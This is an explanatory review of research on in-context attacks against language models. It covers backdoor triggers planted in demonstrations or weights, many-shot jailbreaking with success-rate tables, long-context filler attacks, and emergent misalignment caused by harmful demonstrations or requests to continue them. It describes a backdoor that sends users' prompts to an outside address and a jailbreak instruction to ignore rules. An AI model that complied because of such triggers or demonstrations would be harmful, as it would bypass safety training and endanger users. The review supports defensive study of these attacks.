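GPT-4 was both the most accurate of the four models without an attack and the most vulnerable to this one. Taking a majority vote over ten answers usually improves accuracy, but in 41 of 48 comparisons the attack succeeded at least as often with voting as without it. As with ICLAttack, success could depend heavily on the trigger's position. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time with the trigger at the end of the question but only 10% with it at the beginning. On common-sense questions, the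 trigger's position made no difference.

### Which results held up

A later replication found that the two attacks differed in how well they worked on newer models. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran ICLAttack's trigger-sentence attack on movie reviews and measured success rates of 93% on Llama-2-7B, 48% on Llama-3-8B and about 7% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On news articles, GPT-4o gave the target label 12% of the time, but it also misclassified about 10% of clean articles, so ordinary mistakes may explain much of that figure. Some of the original models were also less vulnerable than first reported. The attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 98% in the original test.

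BadChain held up better. Llama-3-8B added the false step to 98% of triggered GSM8K problems and gave the attacker's answer to 69%. On common-sense questions, it added the step only 29% of the time.

Ren and colleagues propose that a model learns two competing rules from a poisoned prompt: the real task and the backdoor. In a simplified form of their analysis, each demonstration shifts the odds between them:

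new odds of task rule = old odds × P(label | task rule) / P(label | backdoor rule)

Suppose the task rule starts favoured by 1,000 to 1 over the backdoor rule, and each rule gives the label it predicts a probability of 95%. If a compliment contains the trigger and is wrongly labelled "negative", that label has a probability of 5% under the task rule and 95% under the backdoor rule, so the example divides the task rule's odds by 19. Three such examples leave the backdoor rule favoured by about 7 to 1. Complaints that contain the trigger and are correctly labelled "negative" don't change the odds, however many there are, because that label has a probability of 95% under both rules.

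This could explain why GPT-4 followed triggers with wrong labels while GPT-4o mostly ignored triggers with correct ones, although the two tests also used different models and prompts. It also fits a test in which Zhao and colleagues altered the example outputs and added biased instructions. Their attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 in a summarisation task. This explanation doesn't account for why older models followed triggers with correct labels so reliably, but copying whatever came after the same words would.

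An attack can have a high success rate even when the model hasn't learned the hidden rule. In one test, Ren and colleagues used demonstrations meant to make models refuse requests that contained a trigger. GPT-Neo-1.3B refused 90% of those requests, but it also refused 72% of requests without the trigger, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of the trigger.

### Backdoors stored in the weights

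An attacker who supplies the model can plant a trigger without changing the prompt. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers a malicious provider whose customers write their own demonstrations. The attacker doesn't know how a customer will phrase the task, so the backdoor has to work with many different prompts. It also has to leave the model's other abilities intact.

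They fine-tuned models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with a trigger and the target label. The training objective also penalised large changes to the weights:

loss = prediction error on the mixture + λ × distance from the original weights

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then gave each model four ordinary demonstrations in a format that the fine-tuning hadn't used. With movie reviews, the backdoor worked 48% of the time in the smallest model, 99% in the 2.7-billion-weight model and 100% in the largest. In a 14-way classification task, the figures were 2%, 9% and 81%. The largest model's movie-review backdoor also worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 unfamiliar prompts. Customers who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate would tend to pick one that also made the backdoor more reliable.

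When Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into correctly labelled demonstrations, the backdoor worked less often, especially in smaller models. But a customer would have to know the trigger to do this deliberately. The fine-tuning could also cause visible damage. The largest movie-review model's German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 28.5 to 11.8.

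Image models can combine the two designs. A vision transformer can receive one example image with its processed version, then a new image to process in the same way. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) poisoned such a model's training data so that it returned a plain green image only if the example showed a chosen task and the new image contained a green square. The example helps activate the backdoor, but the rule is in the weights. With 121 poisoned samples for brightening dark photographs, one measure of image quality fell by 42% when the trigger was present. With 5,000 samples for segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, performance fell by about 90%. Changing the example barely reduced the damage. Researchers have also built backdoors into models that work with tables, and planted triggers in the saved memories of AI agents.

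### What an attacker must control

| | Rule in the demonstrations | Rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **The examples** | The attacker must write or edit several of them | The user can write all of them |
| **The query** | Someone must add the trigger, or put the query into the altered template | Someone must add the trigger |
| **Finding the trigger** | Anyone who reads the prompt can see it | It need not appear anywhere until someone uses it |
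| **End of the rule** | The altered demonstrations leave the prompt | Further training removes it, or the operator replaces the model |

A backdoor in a prompt affects only requests that include the altered demonstrations. But an application may add the same saved demonstrations to every request, in which case the backdoor lasts until someone deletes the altered ones. Switching to another model may not remove it.

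Removing a backdoor from the weights takes more work. Kandpal and colleagues reduced the backdoor's success rate in one model from 97% to 6%, the original model's level, with 500 steps of further training on books. After training on Wikipedia articles instead, it was still 37%. Later training can also strengthen a stored backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which a trigger makes a model send the user's prompt to an outside address and use the reply in its answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can strengthen this behavior if the trigger appears often enough during training.

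A backdoor trained into a model's weights leaves evidence there. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a small model trained to accept a user's wrong suggestion whenever a certain phrase comes before the question. A tester who only asks the model questions would have to guess the phrase, but an investigator can recover it from the weights. A backdoor planted in a prompt leaves no such evidence in the weights, so the investigator needs a copy of the prompt.

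Examples in a prompt and fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Llama 3.3 70B began to adopt a particular persona once its prompt contained about six facts suggesting it. To make a persona depend on a trigger, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts with trigger tags.

Some of these attacks are less practical than their success rates suggest because the attacker must control the query as well as the examples. Xiang and colleagues assume a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the user's messages and can add the trigger. An attacker with that access could often just change the question. A backdoor is more useful when the attacker can alter the examples once and later has only ordinary access. Zhao and colleagues describe a spam detector whose users can submit messages but can't see the examples.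 A spammer who had tampered with those examples could later get a message through by including the trigger, while the detector kept blocking everyone else's spam.

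## Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also use demonstrations to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Safety training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach chat models to refuse these requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it.

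### From a few examples to hundreds

The first versions, described in 2023, put only a small number of harmful examples before the real request. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues described "few-shot hacking" in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, and Zeming Wei and colleagues studied an "In-Context Attack" in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*.

Over about the same period, some models' context windows became hundreds of times larger, according to Anthropic's research announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking*. In the paper of the same name (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used this extra room for hundreds of examples. They concluded that ordinary safety training could stop the short version of the attack but not the long one.

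The researchers generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse. They shuffled the resulting questions and answers, laid them out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the target question and sent everything as a single request. An attacker outside Anthropic could instead use an openly available model without safety training. The basic attack required API access, because consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

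### Results on the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of bad behaviour:

- **Harmful requests.** A model wrote about 10,000 questions that AI companies' usage policies would forbid it to answer, on topics such as weapons and disinformation.
- **Malevolent personality.** Yes/no questions asked whether the model had traits such as psychopathy or narcissism.
- **Insults.** The questions were harmless, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera, but the assistant in the examples answered each one with abuse.

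For the harmful requests, the researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it judge whether each response was a refusal. It was about 98% accurate on 2,000 hand-labelled responses. Claude 2.0 was also the model under attack, and the table shows how often it gave a harmful response.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
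|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works "consistently" with 256. "Consistently" is a strong word for the results on harmful requests, where the success rate with 205 examples ranged from 39% to 73%. But the rate was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, nearly 70,000 tokens.

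Eliciting insults took far fewer examples. About 8 were enough to make more than half of Claude 2.0's replies insulting, and 256 raised the share above 90%.

The researchers put the personality questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, so the weakness was not specific to one company's training. But a one-word answer is easier to change than a refusal to write detailed instructions, so the result doesn't show that all five models would have complied with harmful requests at the same rate.

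The attack also worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes seemed to make it stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered the unusual formats. Combining the attack with another jailbreak, which adds an agreeable opening to every answer, raised the success rate at every prompt length. Adding a string of characters optimised to make the model comply helped greatly when the prompt had no examples but much less when it had many.

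A separate part of the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests used to compare jailbreaks. Claude 2.0 was among the most resistant models on this benchmark, but many-shot jailbreaking with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of 200 requests. The best rival attack, PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until it works, succeeded on 2%. Adding other jailbreaks to the examples raised the many-shot rate to about 40%. This is a useful check on the original code and design choices, but it is not an outside replication.

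### Examples about a different topic

An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge often can't write examples that contain it. Someone who already had hundreds of correct answers about building a biological weapon would need little help from the model. The attack is therefore much more dangerous if examples on one topic make the model answer questions on another.

To test this, Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 questions about deception and varied the topic of the examples. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. When they repeated the test with other target categories, leaving out the matching examples lowered the success rate in most cases, but the rate still rose as they added more examples.

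A plausible explanation is that the model follows the simplest rule that fits the examples in the prompt. A hundred discriminatory answers fit the rule "write discriminatory text", but a mixture of answers about fraud, violence and discrimination fits the broader rule "answer anything". Anil and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently long and varied prompt could be a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for any request. Matching the examples' topic to the request still made the attack more effective in the HarmBench test, especially when there were few examples.

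### Learning or length

Anil and colleagues attribute the attack to in-context learning. As evidence, they found that the attack's effectiveness and models' performance on harmless tasks both follow power laws as the number of examples grows. But adding examples also makes the prompt longer. If the attack instead works because safety training is less effective in long prompts, an attacker wouldn't need harmful examples, and a filter that looked for them would miss attacks without them.

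Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Their targets were 50 clearly harmful requests that models refused when asked directly.

With a neutral opening instruction, harmful examples had almost no effect until they nearly filled the context window. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 4% of requests after 256 examples and 78% after 512, which brought the prompt to about 128,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 10% and 92%. Llama-3.1-8B never complied. The sudden jump near the context limit looks more like a failure to handle long text than like gradual learning.

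For their other experiments, Kim and colleagues began each prompt with a jailbreak instruction that assigned the model a secret role and told it to ignore its rules. To vary the number of examples without changing the total length, they used 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At full length, attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded at similar rates with the three sets (88%, 85% and 80%). Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the number of examples. At about 8,000 tokens, however, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with long examples, 2% with medium ones and 68% with short ones, so the number of examples, or some other difference between the sets, clearly mattered at that length.

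They also replaced the harmful examples with other material. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B complied when the same jailbreak instruction came first. With the instruction alone, it complied about 3% of the time.

| Material after the instruction | About 4,000 tokens | About 16,000 | About 64,000 | About 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 0% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Varied harmless examples | 57% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
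| One harmless example, repeated | 54% | 49% | 21% | 85% |
| Essays | 86% | 79% | 17% | 15% |
| Meaningless Latin-like text | 48% | 45% | 29% | 95% |

The last four rows contain no harmful behaviour to copy, so learning from harmful examples cannot explain those successes. Length alone cannot explain them either, because at 128,000 tokens, attacks using meaningless text succeeded 95% of the time and those using essays 15%. In most rows the success rate also falls before it rises, and with essays it never recovers. In another test, a single harmless question and answer, perhaps 250 tokens long, raised the success rate from 3% to 83%.

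The jailbreak instruction makes all of these results harder to interpret, because the filler may have made Llama more likely to obey that instruction without weakening its refusals in general. A fairer test would put the same filler after a neutral instruction, as Kim and colleagues did with the harmful examples.

The Qwen models generally resisted meaningless and repeated text better than the Llama models did. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 14% of requests after the instruction alone and 31% after 512 varied harmful examples. Repeating one harmless example 512 times reduced the rate to 3%, and repeating one harmful example reduced it to 1%. Essays initially raised the rate to 49%, but it fell below 1% as more text followed. In very long prompts, only varied harmful examples still helped the attacker on this model, as would be expected if it were learning from them.

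Safety training may also explain why harmful examples were less effective than harmless ones at jailbreaking Llama. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, and afterwards the reverse was true. Kim and colleagues note that Meta, which makes Llama, reported improving Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot attacks through fine-tuning. The tuned model may have learned to treat a run of harmful answers, but not harmless text, as a warning sign.

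Other research supports a separate role for the length of the prompt and the position of the request. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long stretches of harmless, model-written text to harmful requests from HarmBench. This raised attack success rates on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models, and the rates also depended on where the request appeared in the text. With a fixed computing budget, lengthening the text could work better than making more attempts with a short prompt.

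Two of Anil and colleagues' results are hard to explain without learning. In the insult test, the questions were harmless, so the model would have answered them anyway. Losing track of its safety training would not explain why it insulted someone who asked about opera. In the topic test, varied examples made Claude 2.0 answer questions about deception and narrow ones didn't, although both made the prompt longer.

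A fall in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses is weaker evidence of a jailbreak than the responses themselves. Kim and colleagues found that this NLL fell steadily on Llama-3.1-8B as they added examples, even though the model almost never gave a harmful response. They also found that examples on varied topics had no consistent advantage over examples on a single topic. They suggest that their examples, which came largely from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than the newly generated ones Anil and colleagues used.

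Both effects probably contribute. To measure how much each contributes, an experiment would need to compare harmful examples, harmless examples and plain text of the same length, with a neutral opening instruction and the request in the same position. It would need to measure actual responses as well as NLL.

### Current models

It is unclear how well the leading models of 2026 resist many-shot jailbreaking, because recent safety tests mostly measure other attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no many-shot test, even though Anthropic published the original attack. Its long-context section covers only capability. Its safety tests include single harmful requests, conversations with a simulated user who adapts to the model's replies, and an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.3% of single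 harmful requests sent through the API with no system prompt. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google report many-shot results for their own models.

Outside tests have found large differences between companies' models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. The estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

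A model that resists jailbreaks in these areas may still be vulnerable in others. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies invest most in protecting against a few dangerous uses, but the many-shot tests of 2024 also covered insults and discrimination.

Tests with single messages can also make a model look safer than it is. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. These multi-turn attacks differ from many-shot jailbreaking because the model writes its own replies, so the attacker cannot fill the conversation with hundreds of invented answers.

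Longer reasoning may offer some protection. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning before they answered. A variety of attacks then succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions.

Research specifically on many-shot attacks often uses older models and short prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests a defence on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with average prompt lengths between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, although Gemini 2.0 Flash can accept 1 million.

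Attackers may need only a few well-designed examples rather than a long prompt. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an attack that gets around GPT-5.4's safety training by using the model's tendency to complete a pattern from a few examples. *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026) extends the tests from one company's models to 100 combinations of model and reasoning mode from 17 companies, and compares the attack with five others that also rely on in-context learning.

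## When harmful text in a prompt acts as an example to follow

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a model to answer harmful requests like those in the prompt's examples. Bad examples can also change how a model answers ordinary questions on subjects the examples never mention. But models often read harmful text, such as in news reports or search results, without copying it, so something besides the content must make a model treat the text as an example.

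### From fine-tuning to the prompt

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow kind of bad example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

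According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad effect in that experiment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues reported a similar effect without any training. Narrow harmful examples in a prompt led models to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

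Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that such prompts both expose the model to harmful answers and arrange those answers in a repeated question-and-answer pattern that ends with a blank for the model to fill.

### The same answers as examples and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues took reckless financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice from datasets that other researchers had built for fine-tuning experiments. Each prompt contained eight pieces of advice. In the demonstration version, each piece followed the user question it originally answered, and the prompt ended where the model's reply would begin. In the document version, the same eight pieces appeared word for word and in the same order, but as excerpts to consult, without the questions.

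They then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, many of them about its values, its wishes or everyday problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so incoherent replies did not count.

With the financial advice, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject. Demonstrations produced more misaligned replies every time, by 11 to 41 percentage points for finance and 20 to 44 for sports.

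In one pair of prompts, the user had moved abroad and felt isolated. When the prompt presented harmful advice as demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family at home. When the same advice appeared in documents, Gemini reassured the user that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical risk, so part of the effect could have been bad advice on the same topic as the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question related to finance, danger, health or crime. On the remaining 35 questions, the rates were 28.6% and 1.1% for finance, and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports.

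They also tested the prompts in four layouts on 35 new questions from a collection designed to bring out particular character traits. The gap grew to between 51 and 68 points. Documents produced no misaligned replies in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject. In the eighth, which presented the sports advice as a plain transcript, 11.4% of replies were misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues warn that measured misalignment depends heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and the higher rates on the new questions are an example. The gap between demonstrations and documents is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Human readers found the same gap. Two people independently labelled 320 replies without knowing which prompts produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of replies misaligned after financial demonstrations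 and none after financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

### An invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including their headings and whether they contain questions. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each.

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
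|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, presented as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

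The question-and-answer pattern had almost no effect when the labels gave the model a reason not to imitate it. Removing the document heading made no difference either. Asking the model to continue the style had a very large effect, and documents then did more harm than ordinary demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues wrote safe versions of the financial and sports advice, each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, and tested them with the 35 unrelated questions. When the prompt included the request, harmful documents produced misaligned replies 54.3% of the time for both subjects, while safe documents produced none.

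Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this result, because a model that follows an instruction to imitate bad advice will give bad advice. That makes the 68.0% figure less surprising, but it doesn't explain the large effect of the plain demonstrations, which the prompts never asked the model to imitate. Their layout apparently acted as an implicit instruction to imitate them.

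An attacker may not need examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a description of a misaligned character, Gemini gave misaligned replies 68.8% of the time with the financial version and 42.2% with the sports version.

The effect of harmful text therefore also depends on how the prompt presents it. A filter that searches for dangerous sentences would find the same ones in the document prompt and the demonstration prompt, although only the demonstrations changed Gemini's behaviour much. It would also fail to distinguish a harmful log from the same log with a request to continue it.

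### The apparent author

In a chat prompt, harmful text can appear in the assistant's earlier messages or in tool output. Liu and colleagues tested both, using real message roles instead of text that only looked like a conversation. They kept the harmful answers and their order the same, and ended each conversation with either a neutral message or a request to continue the earlier pattern. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

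| Model and subject | Assistant messages, neutral | Assistant messages, request | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Without the request, even a history in which the assistant appeared to have given eight reckless answers had little effect. This is surprising, because demonstrations written out as text made Gemini give misaligned answers more than half the time on the same 35 questions. A model may be more likely to imitate a written pattern when the prompt ends with a blank for the next answer than to imitate its earlier answers in a real conversation that has moved on to a new message.

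Gemini responded to the request about equally whether the harmful answers came from the assistant or from a tool. Grok mostly ignored the request when they came from a tool. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended immediate execution for every crime if the earlier harmful answers came from the assistant, but declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation if they came from a tool. The difference between Grok's two conditions was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two kinds of history also differ in structure, not just in apparent author.

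Gemini's behaviour fits the broader finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) that models identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its role label. Grok's behaviour suggests that some models do use the label, at least for tool output.

The figures for Gemini may be too low. In a second human check, one person reviewed 80 replies from the later experiments without knowing which condition each came from. The reviewer confirmed all 14 replies that Claude had marked as misaligned and found 20 more. The reviewer judged all 11 of the sampled Gemini replies to the request misaligned, while Claude had marked only two of them. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so it can't be used to correct the overall rate. But all the missed cases came from prompts with a request or an attack, so correcting them would widen the differences.

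### Susceptible and resistant models

Many models showed no gap. Besides the financial examples, this comparison used demonstrations of false beliefs, which were wrong but not harmful.

| Model | Examples | After demonstrations | After documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 40.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% |
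| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Both kinds | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from a first test with only 32 replies per condition. If a model gave misaligned replies 5% of the time, a sample of 32 would still contain none about 19% of the time (0.95³²). These three models are clearly more resistant than Gemini, but the test could have missed an effect as weak as Kimi's.

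Liu and colleagues also tested open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 72 billion weights, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Most gave few or no misaligned replies. The highest rate was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B after 128 sports demonstrations. Documents had nearly the same effect (7.7%). Long runs of reckless advice in the prompt often made these models refuse or become incoherent.

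Adding examples didn't help the attacker on Gemini either. The rate was 40.6% after two financial demonstrations and 39.7% after eight, but fell to 7.8% after 64 as refusals became more common. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, success on harmful requests kept rising as examples were added. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline could also come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

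More extreme examples can affect open models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models with eight openly evil answers to general questions. The models' replies to a varied set of user requests averaged 17.5 on a 100-point scale of evilness, compared with 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 49.9 with an instruction to act evil. One of the four was Qwen3.5-27B, although Liu and colleagues found no effect from narrow examples on Qwen3.5. Li and colleagues' test doesn't show that narrow examples affect replies on other topics, because the examples it used were broadly evil.

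### Examples as evidence about a character

One explanation is that demonstrations change which character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, although this changes a model through training rather than through examples in a prompt. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning after they rewarded it for bad answers.

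*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence about the character, using the same kind of odds calculation that Ren and colleagues applied to backdoors. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. A fitted version's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' answer probabilities. But the examples concerned the same trait as the questions, so the test didn't cover the jump from financial advice to unrelated subjects.

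The calculation could explain why presentation matters. Suppose a reckless assistant is three times as likely as a careful one to give a certain piece of bad advice. Eight demonstrations, if each is independent evidence of that strength, multiply the odds that the assistant is reckless by 3⁸, or 6,561. A document by someone else is about equally likely to appear in the prompt whether the assistant is reckless or careful, so it barely changes the odds. A request to continue the document's style makes its contents relevant to the assistant again. But the calculation alone doesn't predict that Gemini would become less misaligned after 64 examples. Something else would have to account for that, such as safety training that teaches the model to recognise long runs of harmful answers.

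Li and colleagues dispute the persona account of emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil replies to requests that were closer, in the original model's internal representation, to the insecure code used for training. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75. When models were prompted with evil demonstrations instead, it averaged +0.43 and varied widely between models. They conclude that fine-tuning on narrow data differs from adopting a general evil character. This doesn't settle how the effects of demonstrations spread, because they measured distance from the insecure code in both cases, and the prompted models had never seen that code.

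Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside the open model gpt-oss-20B and found a pattern in its hidden states that appeared when a prompt combined harmful content with a request to continue. But strengthening the pattern didn't cause misalignment, and weakening it had no clearer effect than changing random patterns did. The pattern may accompany the misalignment without causing it.

### Retrieved documents and system messages

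Retrieval-augmented generation often puts text from strangers into a prompt. Liu and colleagues built a database of equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each of 24 questions per subject. They then gave Gemini the same eight documents with different instructions. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for sports.

When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of replies to finance questions and 2.6% of replies to sports questions on the same topics as the documents were unsafe. When it asked Gemini to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The evidence for a broader effect was weaker. On the 64 general questions, 7 of 154 coherent replies were misaligned when the prompt combined the financial documents with this request, compared with none of 220 without the request, and the difference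 wasn't statistically significant after correction. In the equivalent sports test, 11 of 22 coherent replies were misaligned, but 22 replies are too few for a reliable estimate.

An attacker who can only add a document to a database therefore needs either harmful text that also gets the model to imitate it or an application that presents retrieved text as examples. Developers can mistakenly present text as examples even when no attacker is involved. Liu and colleagues warn that example libraries and replayed assistant conversations can imply a rule of behaviour when they end with an open slot for the next answer.

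Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that included such persuasion. Some contained a direct request for Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, and others contained a false claim of authority for it. They put each attack in a user message and tested the same message with and without a system message marking the block as untrusted evidence. Without the system message, Gemini gave misaligned replies between 40.0% and 56.2% of the time. With it, Gemini gave no misaligned replies in 105 replies for each of the four combinations of attack and subject.

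Gemini was still reading the block. In a separate check with similar system messages, it correctly extracted a code that appeared only in the untrusted text in all 64 attempts per condition. Tagging the text as untrusted inside the user message, with no system message, was much less reliable, and the direct attacks still succeeded 47.6% of the time for finance and 49.5% for sports. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could revise the wording after each failure might do better.

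## How attack strength grows with the number of examples

Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tried. A formula that fits the rise would let a developer test a model with short prompts and estimate the rate for much longer ones. Anil and colleagues proposed a power law, and other researchers have since derived a different formula from probability theory. The two can give very different estimates.

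### The power law

For a prompt with *n* examples, Anil and colleagues fitted the average NLL of a harmful response with this formula:

average NLL = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- ***C*** sets the starting height. With one example, the NLL is *C* + *K*.
- ***α***, the exponent, sets how fast the NLL falls. If *α* is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the part of the NLL above *K*.
- ***K*** is a floor that the NLL approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt becomes.

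When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives:

log(NLL) = log *C* − *α* × log *n*

This is a straight line on a log-log plot, where equal distances along an axis stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100). The line's height at *n* = 1 is its intercept, log *C*, and its steepness is *α*. A positive *K* makes the line bend and level off. Strictly, the intercept describes a prompt with one example, because the formula has no finite value at zero, though Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of the attack's chances with no examples.

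The reported negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a sum over every token in a response, so it is very large for long responses. Claude 2.0's average NLL on harmful requests stayed in the hundreds, even at prompt lengths where the model often complied. The NLL measures the probability of one exact wording, and a model can comply in many other wordings. It translates directly into a success rate only for very short answers, such as "yes" or "no".

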